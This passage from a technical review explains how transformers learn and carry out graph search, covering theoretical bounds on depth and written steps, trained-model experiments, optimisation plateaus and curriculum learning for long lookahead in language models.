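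The models' learning order and errors also suggest a method based on distance. The models learned one-edge paths first and then improved on all longer paths together. A model that climbed one edge at a time would probably have learned the shorter of these paths first. The models made mistakes most often when several other paths were only slightly longer than the shortest, where a rough estimate of distance would be least reliable.

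### Keeping a map of a grid

Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, trained 12-layer GPT-2 models on 4-by-4 grids of nodes. Each node had a random two-letter name, and the prompt described a walk as names alternating with compass directions. One model learned only to continue random walks. Another had to read a walk that visited every node once and then write a shortest path between two nodes. A third began as a copy of the second and trained further on partial random walks.

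The random-walk model has to use all four directions to predict the next name in the walk "aa NORTH bb WEST cc SOUTH dd EAST". If aa is at (0,0), then bb is at (0,1), cc at (−1,1) and dd at (−1,0). One step east leads back to (0,0), so the next name must be aa.

The researchers erased the activations of all the directions except the last, at the input to one layer at a time, and asked the model to complete such loops. With loops of 4 to 12 steps, the model failed almost every time if they erased the directions in the early layers, but succeeded every time if they waited until layer 8. By then, it had stored what it needed in other tokens. A probe provided supporting correlational evidence, since it could read each node's coordinates from the activations at layer 8 with an R² of 0.93, where 1 would be perfect.

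For loops of only two steps, out and back, the model recovered fully by layer 2, using a simpler method in which first-layer heads attend to the node before last. When the researchers copied the first layer's output for a direction into a different walk, the model moved in that direction from its new position in 97.4% of trials. That output therefore works as an instruction, such as "go east", that doesn't depend on the starting node.

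The two shortest-path models had no sharp change at any layer. Their accuracy recovered gradually as the researchers erased the directions at later layers, which suggests that the models used the directions throughout. The model trained only on complete walks scored 100% on its own task but 0% on walks of any other length. It gave nearly the same activations to nodes that were mirror images of each other, apparently a shortcut that suited its very regular training walks. Extra training on random walks made the third model more flexible, but it still depended on the directions in the same way.

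Part of the difference may come from the tests, because the researchers tested the random-walk model on loops and the others on shortest paths. Erasing activations also puts a model in a state that never occurs in ordinary use, which is one reason Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer patching. The random-walk model never had a goal to reach, so it learned to track its position in the graph rather than to search. Baumgartner and colleagues say they have not explained how the shortest-path models fail, or what happens in the middle layers of the random-walk model.

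### Why the algorithms differ

These algorithms differ largely because the problems differ. Backward chaining suits trees because each node has a single parent. On an undirected graph with cycles, any neighbour of the goal might lead back to the start, and the shortest path depends on distances, so a map of distances is more useful. The number of layers also matters. A two-layer model that could climb only one edge per layer would never reach the start of a nine-edge path, but on ten-node graphs it can represent every edge in relation to the others.

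The attention mask probably also plays a part. In Brinkmann and colleagues' model, an edge's tokens could draw only on edges listed before them. In Saparov and colleagues' models, every token could attend to every other, so any node could merge with any other node in any layer.

Whether a transformer learns an algorithm can depend on its training data. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) reports this for simplified one-layer transformers that judge whether two nodes are connected. One layer can handle graphs in which connected nodes are at most three edges apart. Models trained on graphs up to that limit could learn the general algorithm. When the longest distance in the training graphs was two edges, models struggled to learn it, and when it was four, they used a shortcut for the graphs beyond the limit.

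No experiment has varied all of these factors on a single task. Chance may matter too. Brinkmann and colleagues cite earlier work on modular addition, in which small changes to the training settings produced different algorithms for the same problem.

The absence of A\* is easier to explain, because A\* closes nodes one after another, hundreds of them in a large maze, and a few layers can't take that many sequential steps. Depth-first search, which Ma and Sojoudi study as a written trace, has the same problem. All the models in this section spread the work over many tokens in parallel and use their layers to combine the results. In Brinkmann and colleagues' model, the comma tokens climb the tree at the same time as the final token, and in path merging every node extends its set at once. The spectral rule is closest to A\*, because its distance to the goal serves the same purpose as the heuristic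 h. But it keeps no open list, so after a wrong turn it has no record of other options to go back to.

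## How much search can a given number of layers do, and what do written steps add?

In idealised transformers, each added layer doubles or triples the longest path that a single forward pass can trace. With written steps, a model with only two layers can carry out an ordinary search however long the path is, using one forward pass per step. Both results concern what a transformer's weights can represent, and the proofs that training finds such weights rely on stronger simplifying assumptions.

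### Searching by multiplying a matrix

The basic problem is reachability, also called connectivity, and matrix arithmetic can solve it. Take the one-way chain 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → 5. Its adjacency matrix A has a row and a column for each node, with a 1 in row i and column j if an edge runs from i to j. Put 1s on the diagonal as well, so that standing still counts as a step. Multiplying A by itself gives A², and multiplying A² by itself gives A⁴:

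```
    A              A²             A⁴
1 1 0 0 0      1 2 1 0 0      1 4 6 4 1
0 1 1 0 0      0 1 2 1 0      0 1 4 6 4
0 0 1 1 0      0 0 1 2 1      0 0 1 4 6
0 0 0 1 1      0 0 0 1 2      0 0 0 1 4
0 0 0 0 1      0 0 0 0 1      0 0 0 0 1
```

Each entry counts the ways to get from the row's node to the column's node in one, two or four steps. Reachability depends only on whether the entry is zero. In A, node 1 reaches only node 2. In A² it also reaches node 3, because there is an edge from 1 to 2 and another from 2 to 3. In A⁴ it reaches node 5, because A² has non-zero entries from 1 to 3 and from 3 to 5. Two multiplications cover paths of four edges, and ten would cover paths of 1,024. Path merging, the algorithm that Saparov and colleagues found in trained models, applies the same idea to sets of nodes.

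Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, constructed a transformer that carries out this procedure. One layer checks, for every three nodes i, k and j, whether short paths lead from i to k and from k to j. The next layer marks j as reachable from i if any k passed the check. Each pair of layers doubles the distance covered. Including the layers that set up the calculation and read off the answer, the transformer uses 2⌈log₂ n⌉ + 18 layers for a graph of n nodes. By that formula, 32 layers are enough for 128 nodes and 80 layers for about 2.1 billion.

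Those figures cover only the number of layers. The construction also needs a padding token for every triple of nodes, or about two million tokens for 128 nodes, so no real language model with 80 layers could use it on a graph with billions of nodes.

### Are that many layers necessary?

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, reached a similar result by comparing transformers with networks of many small-memory machines that exchange messages in rounds. They proved that one transformer layer can carry out one round, with a single extra layer for the whole computation. Known methods find the connected parts of a graph in about log D rounds, where D is the diameter, the greatest distance between any two connected nodes. So about log D layers suffice, which is few even for a huge graph if every connected pair is close together.

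The claim that transformers *need* about log D layers depends on a conjecture. Computer scientists widely believe that a network of such machines needs a number of rounds proportional to log N to tell one ring of N nodes from two separate rings of N/2, but nobody had proved it when Sanford and colleagues wrote. They showed that the machines can also imitate a transformer, using a limited number of rounds per layer, so a transformer that solved connectivity with too few layers would disprove the conjecture.

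The argument also requires a narrow model, in which the number of heads times the length of the vectors stays well below D. Without that condition the claim fails, because a model whose vectors were as long as its input could gather the whole graph into one vector in a single layer. The part of the layer that works on each token separately could then do the search, since the proof places no limit on what that part can compute.

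Merrill and Sabharwal give a different argument. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class of problems solvable by circuits of fixed depth and moderate size. Most theorists think connectivity lies outside TC⁰, but this too is unproved. Widening the vectors doesn't help unless the width grows faster than any power of the input length.

To see whether training finds such solutions, Sanford and colleagues used a string puzzle that works like following a chain of edges. Starting from the last letter, the model finds that letter's previous occurrence, moves to the letter right after it, and does this k times in total. In "baebcabebdea", the last letter is a. The previous a is followed by b, so one hop gives b. The b before that one is followed by c, so two hops give c. They proved that ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers with one attention head each are enough to solve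 the puzzle.

They then trained models with two to six layers on a mixture of 0 to 16 hops. Models with four layers solved up to 4 hops, those with five layers up to 8, and those with six up to 16, as the formula predicts. Their attention patterns also resembled those in the proof. This is good evidence that training can find a doubling method, but the training mixture included many easy cases, and the puzzle never requires choosing between branches.

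### The limit of 3^L

An estimate like "about log D" leaves out constants, so it can't predict exactly where a given model will fail. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu, Jia and Sharan proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can solve connectivity on every graph of diameter up to exactly 3^L.

The reach triples because attention matches nodes whose lists overlap and then combines those lists. Each node has its own token, whose vector begins as a list of the node and its neighbours. Suppose that after some layer each vector covers every node within three edges, and that nodes i and j are six edges apart. Their lists share the node halfway between them, so attention in the next layer can match i with j. Node i then adds j's list to its own. That list extends three edges beyond j, so the reach of i grows from three edges to nine.

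This works on graphs with two-way edges, the kind Ye and colleagues study. With one-way edges, two nodes that can both reach a third may have no path between them.

They also proved that the limit is tight. For every setting of non-negative weights, some graph of diameter 3^L + 1 defeats the model, provided the graphs are large enough:

| Layers | Longest distance the model can handle | Diameter at which some graph defeats it | Number of nodes from which the proof applies |
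|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 10 | 23 |
| 3 | 27 | 28 | 65 |
| 4 | 81 | 82 | 191 |

The simplified model has one attention head per layer and omits softmax, which turns attention scores into proportions that sum to one. It also appends each layer's output to the vector instead of adding it to the existing values, so the vectors double in length at every layer. The model predicts only which pairs of nodes are connected, not the next step on a path, so its limits aren't directly comparable with the lookaheads in earlier sections.

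Trained versions behaved as the theorem predicts, even though training did not force their weights to be non-negative. A two-layer model trained on 24-node graphs was over 99% accurate on pairs up to nine edges apart and unreliable beyond that. A three-layer model trained on 64-node graphs had a similar cutoff at 27 edges. A standard two-layer transformer also had its cutoff at nine.

### When training finds the algorithm

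A transformer that can represent the algorithm does not always learn it. Ye and colleagues trained standard two-layer transformers on random graphs of 20 nodes, in which each possible edge appeared with probability 0.08. The models were almost perfect on new graphs of this kind, but they got almost no graphs entirely right when each graph was two separate chains of ten nodes. Connected nodes in these graphs are at most nine edges apart, which is within the two-layer limit. The models also failed on two separate cliques of ten nodes, where every pair of nodes in a clique shares an edge. Adding layers and adjusting the training settings did not help.

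This happens because the trained weights combine matrix multiplication with a shortcut that classifies two nodes as connected if both have many edges. The shortcut often works on random graphs, because nodes with many edges usually belong to the same large connected part, but it fails completely on two separate cliques, where every node has many edges.

How much the model relies on the shortcut instead of multiplication depends on the training graphs. If two connected nodes are 12 edges apart, a two-layer model can't find the path by multiplication, but training still rewards it for answering "connected", which the shortcut can do. Disconnected graphs discourage the shortcut because it links nodes that have no path between them. When most training graphs have diameters within the model's limit, this effect outweighs the reward for using the shortcut, and the shortcut fades. It grows if many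 connected pairs are farther apart than the limit.

This suggests removing the training graphs that the model is too small to solve. When Ye and colleagues trained the same standard two-layer transformer only on graphs of diameter up to nine, it generalised to the two chains and also did better on the cliques. In their simplified model, a small share of graphs beyond the limit did no harm. The training set must still include graphs at the limit, so it is also possible to remove too many.

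The proof behind this rule assumes non-negative weights that treat all nodes alike, and it replaces the usual training loss with one that is easier to analyse. It describes where training can settle if disconnected graphs penalise the shortcut strongly enough. The evidence for standard transformers is therefore experimental and comes from small graphs.

### How many written steps does a search need?

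The number of written steps a model needs depends on how many layers it has. For the string puzzle, Sanford and colleagues proved that a one-layer model must write at least k tokens to make k hops, unless it is very wide. A thousand hops would take 11 layers and no written steps, or one layer and a thousand written tokens.

Writing only a few tokens does not help much. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a model whose written steps grow only as the logarithm of the input length can still solve only problems in TC⁰. *Let Me Think!* (2025) considers a graph made of two separate paths of length L, where the task is to say which of two endpoints lies on the same path as the start. It models each reasoning step as looking up the neighbours of one node. With at most (L − 2)/2 look-ups, any method is right exactly half the time, while L − 1 look-ups are enough to always be right.

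*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit without relying on any unproved conjecture. It applies to transformers with a fixed number of layers and heads, in which each head attends to a single token. On the hardest graphs, such a model must write a number of tokens proportional to |E| log |V|, where |E| is the number of edges and |V| the number of nodes. This is roughly the length of the edge list, and a written trace of breadth-first search achieves it. The limit covers only the worst case, and real attention heads can attend to many tokens at once.

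They also trained transformers on random graphs without cycles, with 5 to 35 nodes. Without written steps, the models did no better than chance on all but the smallest graphs. With a trace of about that length, they were perfect at every size. The failure without steps may not come from a limit on what a forward pass can represent, because Saparov and colleagues trained small models to search graphs of up to 41 nodes internally.

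### Depth-first search with two heads

Ma and Sojoudi found that two layers are enough for a transformer to write out a depth-first search, one node per token, though one layer is poorly suited to the task.

The prompt lists the edge from C to F as C, then F. To leave C, the model must find an edge that starts at C and write the node where it ends. In a one-layer model, the final token attends to F before F's representation contains any information about the C in front of it. The final token must therefore gather enough of the edge list to determine which nodes are paired.

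Ma and Sojoudi prove that this requires a large model by comparing it with a known problem about messages. One person holds a long table of bits and sends a message to another, who wants a single entry. If the sender doesn't know which entry, the message must contain almost the whole table. On a graph of N nodes with many edges, the table has about N² entries, so a one-layer model needs a size of order N². Size here means the amount of information that one layer can deliver to one token, which is the number of heads times the length of the vectors times the number of bits per value. A two-layer model needs a size of only about N log N. For a thousand nodes, ignoring constants, that is roughly ten thousand instead of a million. The two-layer model doesn't reduce the number of parameters by the same proportion, because its weight matrices also have about N² entries.

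In the two-layer model, the first layer copies into each token's vector the node that came just before it. The token F now records the whole street from C to F, and each token in the trace records a whole move. Two heads in the second layer then score the possible next nodes:

- The forward head gives a high score, c₁, to every node that an edge leads to from the current node, and subtracts at least as much for every node already in the trace.
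- The backtracking head looks at moves into and out of the current node. A trip to a child and back cancels out, so what remains is a lower score, c₂, for the node from which the search first arrived.

Negative totals count as zero. The town from the first section shows how the two heads work together:

| Trace so far | Forward head | Backtracking head | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| S, A, B | No street leaves B | A scores c₂ | Back to A |
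| S, A, B, A | B is already in the trace | S scores c₂ | Back to S |
| S, A, B, A, S | C scores c₁ | Nothing left to score | On to C |
| S, A, B, A, S, C | D and F both score c₁ | S scores c₂ | On to D or F |

The last row shows why c₁ must be larger than c₂. The model can always go back to S, but it does so only when there is no new node to move to. At every step, the heads reconstruct the visited nodes and the route back from the trace, without a written list of either.

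### What extra layers add to a written search

More layers let the model check further ahead before each written move. Ma and Sojoudi proved that for k ≥ 3, a transformer with k layers can do depth-first search with a horizon of 1 + 2^(k−3) edges. That is 2 edges for three layers, 3 for four, 5 for five and 9 for six. Before each move, the model checks whether it can reach the goal through an unvisited neighbour within the horizon. If it can, it moves to that neighbour, and otherwise it follows the ordinary depth-first rule.

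In the town, the goal G is three edges from S by way of C. A three-layer model can't search that far ahead, so if it takes streets in alphabetical order, it explores A and B first and writes S, A, B, A, S, C, F, G. A four-layer model finds the route through C internally and writes S, C, F, G, which is four fewer moves.

This construction lets every token attend to every other, which most language models do not allow. It also tests only whether a neighbour is within range, so it may choose a longer route when several neighbours qualify. Ma and Sojoudi do not claim that the search becomes exponentially shorter, because the model has no guidance when the goal is beyond the horizon.

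### Learning the search from traces

The weights above were set by hand. Ma and Sojoudi also proved that training on search traces can find the two-layer solution, and they formalized all their proofs in the proof checker Lean. The training set is one graph with its nodes renamed in every possible way. In this graph, a short chain leads to a node with several dead-end children, and the traces show the search visiting each child, returning, and finally backing out. After enough training on this one shape, the model's worst error approaches zero on every directed graph with the same number of nodes.

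One test used 64,325 positions from searches of 300 random 16-node graphs. The model soon learned to choose a legal move in almost all of them, but took about 500 times as long to get the rest right. In those remaining positions, the current node also had an edge back to the node the search had come from, which made going back look like going forward.

Ma and Sojoudi's proof simplifies training by fixing the first layer and the outputs of the two heads in advance, so the model only has to learn where the heads should attend. The starting weights must be small and slightly uneven, because if they were all equal, the backtracking head could stay inactive permanently. The theorem assumes idealised, continuous-time training, and its guarantee does not extend to graphs with more nodes than the model was built for.

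The earlier paper *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* covers one-layer transformers that learn to find paths in trees. The model writes the path from the goal up to the root, then reverses it. This backward chaining never reaches a dead end, because each node in a tree has only one parent.

### Learning from rewards alone

Training on traces gives the model examples of searches. In 2026, two groups proved that a model can learn step-by-step procedures through reinforcement learning without such examples.

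In *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied a model that explores a hidden tree in which every node has either k children or none. At each step, the model receives the name of its current node and whether that node is a branching point, a wrong endpoint or the goal. It can then move to the parent node or choose a child, and it gets a reward only for reaching the goal.

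Here too, two attention heads are enough. One lowers the scores of moves the model has already tried at the current node. The other raises the score for going up at a wrong endpoint and lowers it at a branching point. Once the model has tried every child, all the downward moves score lower than going up, so the model goes up. The result is random depth-first search, which picks at random among untried children.

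The model learns this in two stages:

1. On trees of depth 1, it learns to retreat from wrong endpoints and not to repeat moves. It still does badly on deeper trees, with a success rate that falls by a factor of about k for each extra level. On a depth-1 tree the only branching point is the root, so the model has never had to give up on a branching point and go up.
2. On trees of depth 2, it learns to do that, and can then search deeper trees of any shape allowed by the set-up, up to a depth fixed in advance, with a success rate as close to 100% as one likes.

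The environment helps the model learn by ending an attempt without reward if the model repeats a move, so wandering in circles can't eventually succeed. The proof also freezes most of the weights before the second stage, and the training time it guarantees grows exponentially with the depth of the deepest trees. The researchers report that simulations on trees up to depth 4, with three children per branching point, broadly agreed with the theory, though they kept training one of the weight matrices that the proof freezes.

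Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, used a graph made of two separate chains of n nodes. The model is given a node on one chain and must name that chain's last node. It may write any number of nodes before answering, and reward depends only on the final answer. This is traversal more than search, because each node has at most one edge leading out. Ran-Milo and colleagues proved, assuming that connectivity lies outside TC⁰, that no transformer with a fixed number of layers can always answer in one forward pass, while a one-layer model can succeed by writing the chain out node by node.

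Whether reinforcement learning finds that method depends on easy examples. If a fixed share of the training problems start near the end of a chain, the time a one-layer model takes to learn to step forward reliably grows polynomially with n. If every problem starts far from the end, that time grows exponentially. An untrained model sometimes jumps between the chains, so after a long walk its position no longer depends on which chain it started on, and it reaches the right endpoint about half the time. A small improvement in its steps then barely changes the reward, which gives training almost no signal. When the walk starts near the end of a chain, the same improvement raises the reward immediately.

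The proof makes the task easier by assuming that the model initially has a slight preference for forward steps over backward ones, writes only node names and never writes the same node twice in a row. It also assumes that the model receives each edge as a single token and that training changes only the attention weights. Experiments without most of these assumptions gave similar results. On chains of 12 nodes, a model trained only on problems that started within four steps of the end solved every test problem, including those that started 11 steps away.

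The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen2.5 3B, a small language model, on shuffled lists of equations in which each variable depends on another. On problems that needed 14 steps, a model trained on 1 to 14 steps scored 95.7%, one trained on up to 9 scored 80.6%, and one trained on up to 4 scored 1.2%. The last score exaggerates the failure to reason, because only 7.3% of that model's outputs were in the required format.

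In these experiments, training on hard problems did no harm as long as there were easy ones too, whereas Ye and colleagues found that too many hard graphs led their models to learn a shortcut. The results probably differ because a model that writes its steps can handle a longer chain by writing more of them, while a model that must answer in one forward pass can only learn shortcuts from graphs beyond its limit.

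## Why does learning get harder as the graph grows, and do larger models help?

Learning gets harder because training is more likely to get stuck on larger graphs, even when the model has enough layers for the search. Adding parameters did not fix this in small models trained from scratch. But much larger pretrained models learned to search further ahead when their training moved gradually from easy to hard problems.

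### Fewer runs succeed on larger graphs

The model that searched 41-node graphs almost perfectly was Saparov and colleagues' best. To find out how often training succeeds, they trained eight-layer models with a hidden width of 16 on balanced graphs, raising the maximum graph size from 9 nodes to 49. At each size, they trained 14 models with different random starting weights (seeds). They counted a run as successful if the model got at least 99.5% of its training problems right after 236 million examples.

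The share of successful runs fell towards zero as the graphs grew. Frydenlund reads the chart of these results as showing a success rate below 20% for graphs of more than 40 nodes, which means at most two successes in 14 runs. Even the best of the successful models made more errors on new graphs as the maximum graph size rose.

These figures depend on when the researchers stopped training. The successful 41-node model saw 883 million examples, nearly four times as many, so some of the failed runs might have succeeded with more training.

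### Wider models get stuck too

Next, Saparov and colleagues kept the maximum graph size at 31 nodes and widened the model. They compared models with 0.9, 1.3, 6.0 and 60.4 million parameters, excluding embeddings (the weights that turn tokens into vectors), with four seeds for each.

The loss, the measure of error that training reduces, fell to about 1, stayed there for a while, and fell again only when the model found a real solution. Larger models reached this plateau sooner but did not consistently need fewer examples to leave it, even though the largest had 67 times as many parameters as the smallest.

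A loss of 1 is about what a model would get by guessing among three options (ln 3 ≈ 1.1). So a model on the plateau may have learned that the answer is one of the start's neighbours, but not which one. When Frydenlund's models failed on star graphs, they likewise gave every neighbour of the centre the same probability.

### Writing the search out does not remove the difficulty

Saparov and colleagues then let the model use written steps in two ways.

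In the depth-first version, the model saw the graph and part of a search trace, and had to name the next node to visit. Any legal move counted as correct. Three layers were enough at every graph size tried, so larger graphs do not seem to need more layers, but the model still learned more slowly on them.

The other version, selection-inference, splits each search step in two. In the town from the first section, suppose the search has followed the streets from S to A and from A to B. The model must first select a visited corner that leads to an unvisited one, which is S, and then infer an unvisited corner that S leads to, which is C. With four layers, the models learned to select well but did poorly at inferring on large graphs. This is surprising, because inferring only requires finding one edge out of a known node, but it matches Frydenlund's finding that models could pick an arm of a star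 graph and then fail to follow it.

The table shows the range of each test:

| Task | Layers in the graph-size test | Maximum graph sizes tried (nodes) | Parameters in the model-size test (millions) | Maximum graph size in the model-size test (nodes) | Were larger models cheaper to train? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in one forward pass | 8 | 9–49 | 0.9–60.4 | 31 | No clear pattern |
| Next depth-first step | 3 | 11–47 | 0.4–47.2 | 35 | Fewer examples, but more arithmetic in total |
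| Selection-inference | 4 | 13–45 | 3.2–40.3 | 45 | No |

A seven-layer model trained to write out depth-first searches was perfect when the search did not have to back up, but it scored 56% when the search had to back up past two visited nodes and 15% when it had to back up past 15. Saparov and colleagues largely fixed this by inserting blank tokens at random places in the training traces, so that the model could not rely on a node being at a particular position. Accuracy rose to at least 97% for distances up to eight and 87% for 15. Poor backtracking can't be the whole reason that larger graphs are hard, though, because the graph-size tests already used training examples with every backtracking distance equally common.

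These results seem to conflict with the maze experiments in *Beyond Semantics*, where the models Valmeekam and colleagues trained on A\* traces wrote valid searches of 900-cell mazes. In a maze, a model can work out a cell's neighbours from its coordinates and then check for walls, whereas the node numbers in the graph experiments are arbitrary, so the model has to find every edge in a shuffled list. The maze models were also several times larger than any in the table. The graph experiments therefore show that written search is hard to learn on graphs like these, but they don't show that it always fails on large graphs.

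### Why capacity alone cannot explain the failures

Eight layers are more than enough for path merging, so the models don't appear to need more layers or parameters to represent the search. Path merging doubles its reach with each layer, so eight layers can cover 128 edges. The longest lookahead that fits in a 49-node graph is 24 edges (two arms of 24 edges each, plus the start), which needs only six layers. Limited capacity also doesn't explain why some seeds succeed and others fail at the same graph size, since those models have the same capacity.

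Limited capacity does not explain the difficulty when the model writes out its search steps either. Ma and Sojoudi proved that a two-layer transformer can carry out depth-first search. Its vectors must grow with the graph to distinguish the 2^N possible sets of visited nodes in a graph of N nodes, but their length grows only in proportion to N. Saparov and colleagues increased the number of parameters more than a hundredfold in their depth-first test, and training did not become easier.

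The failed runs of Saparov and colleagues may have included training graphs that the models could not solve. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, such graphs led models to learn a shortcut. But those models did well on graphs like the ones in training, whereas the failed runs never mastered their training graphs. Eight layers could also, in principle, handle every lookahead in the graphs that the failed runs trained on. The explanation could still apply if the merges that models learn are much less efficient than ideal ones.

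### Getting stuck on the plateau

The remaining explanation is optimisation, meaning that suitable weights exist but training takes a long time to find them. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) finds that transformers learning algorithmic tasks stay on a loss plateau while their attention slowly learns which tokens to draw on. In this early phase, they tend to repeat tokens in their output and to give different tokens similar internal vectors. It is still unclear why attention learns so slowly on these tasks.

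Search seems especially prone to this problem because, as with the star graphs, a partly correct chain of look-ups does not improve the answer. A larger graph allows longer paths and more wrong edges at each look-up. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) reports a similar difficulty with questions that require a model to combine k facts without writing anything down. The amount of training data needed grew exponentially with k, mainly because the number of possible combinations of facts grew so quickly.

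Balanced graphs may add to the difficulty, because the easy cases that help a model start learning become rarer as the maximum lookahead rises. With at most 9 nodes, every problem has a lookahead of 4 or less, but with 49 nodes, only about one in six does.

Some of Frydenlund's failed runs suggest that the models were learning slowly rather than not at all. In one experiment, the star graphs had five arms of up to six edges, with the length varying between graphs. None of the five runs reached the 95% accuracy needed to count as a success, but all of them beat chance by more than ten percentage points. Frydenlund thinks that such models had got past the main obstacle and would have learned the task with more training. With longer arms, fewer runs beat chance by that much. Frydenlund suspects that adding arms and lengthening them cause different problems, and leaves open why the task is so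 hard to learn without easier versions of it.

A graph's structure also affects how hard it is to learn, along with its number of nodes. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) tested models that had to learn from training examples which nodes were connected. The models did well on low-dimensional grids and worse on higher-dimensional grids and on graphs made of many separate chains. In the hard cases, training on larger graphs helped more than using a larger model.

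### Do the results depend on the set-up?

The models of Saparov and colleagues were unusual in ways that could have affected the results. They had only one attention head per layer and used one-hot embeddings, which gave each token and each position its own slot in the vector and prevented the model from learning a more compact code. The researchers also trained every model size with the same optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights), Sophia, and the same learning rate. Larger models often need a different learning rate, so this choice may have hidden some of the benefit of size.

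To check the effect of the architecture, Saparov and colleagues repeated the one-pass experiments with a design closer to that of today's language models. It used learned embeddings and rotary position encoding, and tokens could attend only to earlier ones. Larger graphs were still harder to learn, and increasing the model from 2.2 to 60.4 million parameters did not make 31-node graphs easier. They ran only two seeds per setting.

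Frydenlund's experiments partly check the other results. They used models with two heads per layer, trained with Adam, a more common optimiser, and success also became rarer as the graphs grew. But these too were small models trained from scratch, so the agreement is weak evidence about much larger ones.

Saparov and colleagues noted that much larger models might learn to search, and that other training procedures or architectures might help. They suggested, for example, looped transformers, which repeat the same layers and so could run for more rounds on a harder graph. *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) applies this idea to graph connectivity, using one attention block with the same weights in every loop.

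### Starting with easy problems

Another suggestion was curriculum learning, which means training on easy problems before harder ones. Saparov and other researchers at Purdue University tested it two years later in *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (Huang, Nickell and colleagues, 2026). They fine-tuned pretrained language models to name the next step of a proof in a single forward pass. The proofs used invented words, such as "zorbi", and each proof corresponded to a path in a graph.

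In the first stage, the lookahead was at most 8, with every value equally likely. Once the model got 98% of recent training problems right, the maximum rose to 16, then 24, and so on. The number of invented words grew at the same time. With this curriculum, Qwen3-0.6B, which has 600 million parameters, reached 98% accuracy on problems with lookaheads up to 256. When trained on the full range from the beginning, the same model stayed at about 45%, roughly what guessing between two branches would give.

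The curriculum mattered less for shorter searches. Up to a lookahead of 128, the model learned with or without it, and the curriculum only reduced the computation needed by a factor of 1.25 to 2.27. Step size also mattered. Training stalled at 128 when the maximum lookahead was raised by 64 at a time, and at 192 when it was raised by 32. With steps of 1, training did not stall, but it reached only 145 after the same amount of computation that steps of 8 needed to reach 256.

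A problem with lookahead 256 can contain 513 nodes, about ten times as many as the largest graphs in the earlier experiments. But the hardest problems had only two branches, one right and one wrong. With the same computing budget, Huang and colleagues' model reached a lookahead of 128 with two branches, but only 72 with three and 64 with four. So the curriculum increased how far the model could search much more than how many branches it could handle.

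### Larger models help, up to a point

Huang and colleagues also used the curriculum to compare four sizes of Pythia, a family of language models pretrained on the same data. Even the smallest had more parameters than any model in the earlier size tests. The table gives the lookahead each model reached after 10²¹ arithmetic operations and its estimated ceiling, based on a curve fitted to its progress.

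| Model | Lookahead reached | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 9 | Not fitted; no further progress |
| Pythia-410M | 44 | 51 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 58 | 82 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 94 | 235 |

Larger models clearly did better here, unlike in the earlier tests, but their estimated ceilings are less certain. With more training, Pythia-1.4B reached 75, and its last five steps took about 42% of its total computation, so a ceiling near 82 is plausible. Pythia-2.8B reached only 133, so its estimated ceiling of 235 is a long extrapolation. Factors other than size also matter, because Qwen3-0.6B has an estimated ceiling of 324, well above those of the larger Pythia models.

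If these ceilings are real, a shortage of layers doesn't explain them. Pythia-160M has 12 layers, which is enough for ideal path merging to reach 2,048 edges, but the model only reached a lookahead of 9.

The clearest evidence for the optimisation explanation is a comparison of starting weights. When Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B from random weights with the same curriculum, it reached a lookahead of 35. The pretrained version got that far with about 1/117 of the computation. Pythia-1.4B reached 23 from random weights, and its pretrained version matched that with about 1/53 of the computation. The two versions of each model have the same layers and number of parameters, so they can represent the same searches and differ only in their starting weights.

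Pretraining also makes it harder to isolate the effect of model size. A larger Pythia model learns more from the same text, so it starts the curriculum with both more parameters and better pretrained weights. Training the four sizes from scratch would have separated the two effects, but Huang and colleagues did not do this.

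## How far ahead can large language models search, with and without written steps?

Without written steps, large language models that learn only from the final answer can search about five steps ahead. This limit depends heavily on the training data. When models write out their reasoning, they can search around a hundred steps ahead in tests from 2025, but beyond that they also fail abruptly. These failures seem to come mostly from overlooking edges and stopping too early.

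### Star graphs in a single forward pass

In April 2026, Xu and colleagues measured the first limit on star graphs, where the lookahead equals the length of the arms. The model reads a shuffled list of edges, the centre and the goal, and names the first node of the arm that ends in the goal. Each model trained on graphs with one arm length and one number of arms, so it could not work up from shorter arms. The training signal came only from the answer. The researchers started with arms of three edges and, if a model learned those, trained a fresh copy of the original model on arms of four, and so on until a model failed.

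A guess among the centre's k neighbours is right 1/k of the time, so accuracy on two arms is not comparable with accuracy on ten. The researchers therefore rescaled it:

skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Skill is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy, so an accuracy of 70% gives a skill of 0.4 with two arms and 0.67 with ten. A model counted as able to plan at a given lookahead if, for at least one of five arm counts (2, 3, 4, 5 and 10), a guesser would have had no more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing at least as well.

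This is a low bar. With ten arms and 100 test graphs, 26 right answers are enough, so a model can pass while failing most of the time. For the models that the researchers trained, the bar made little difference, because nearly all of them ended up either close to perfect or no better than chance:

| Model | Training graphs per setting | Longest lookahead learned | Arm counts learned at that lookahead |
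|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer (1.6 million parameters) | 100,000 | 3 | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10,000 | 3 | All five |
| Qwen3-8B | 10,000 | 4 | 3, 4, 5, 10 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2,000 | 4 | All five |
| Qwen3-32B | 2,000 | 5 | 4, 5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 | 2, 3, 5, 10 |

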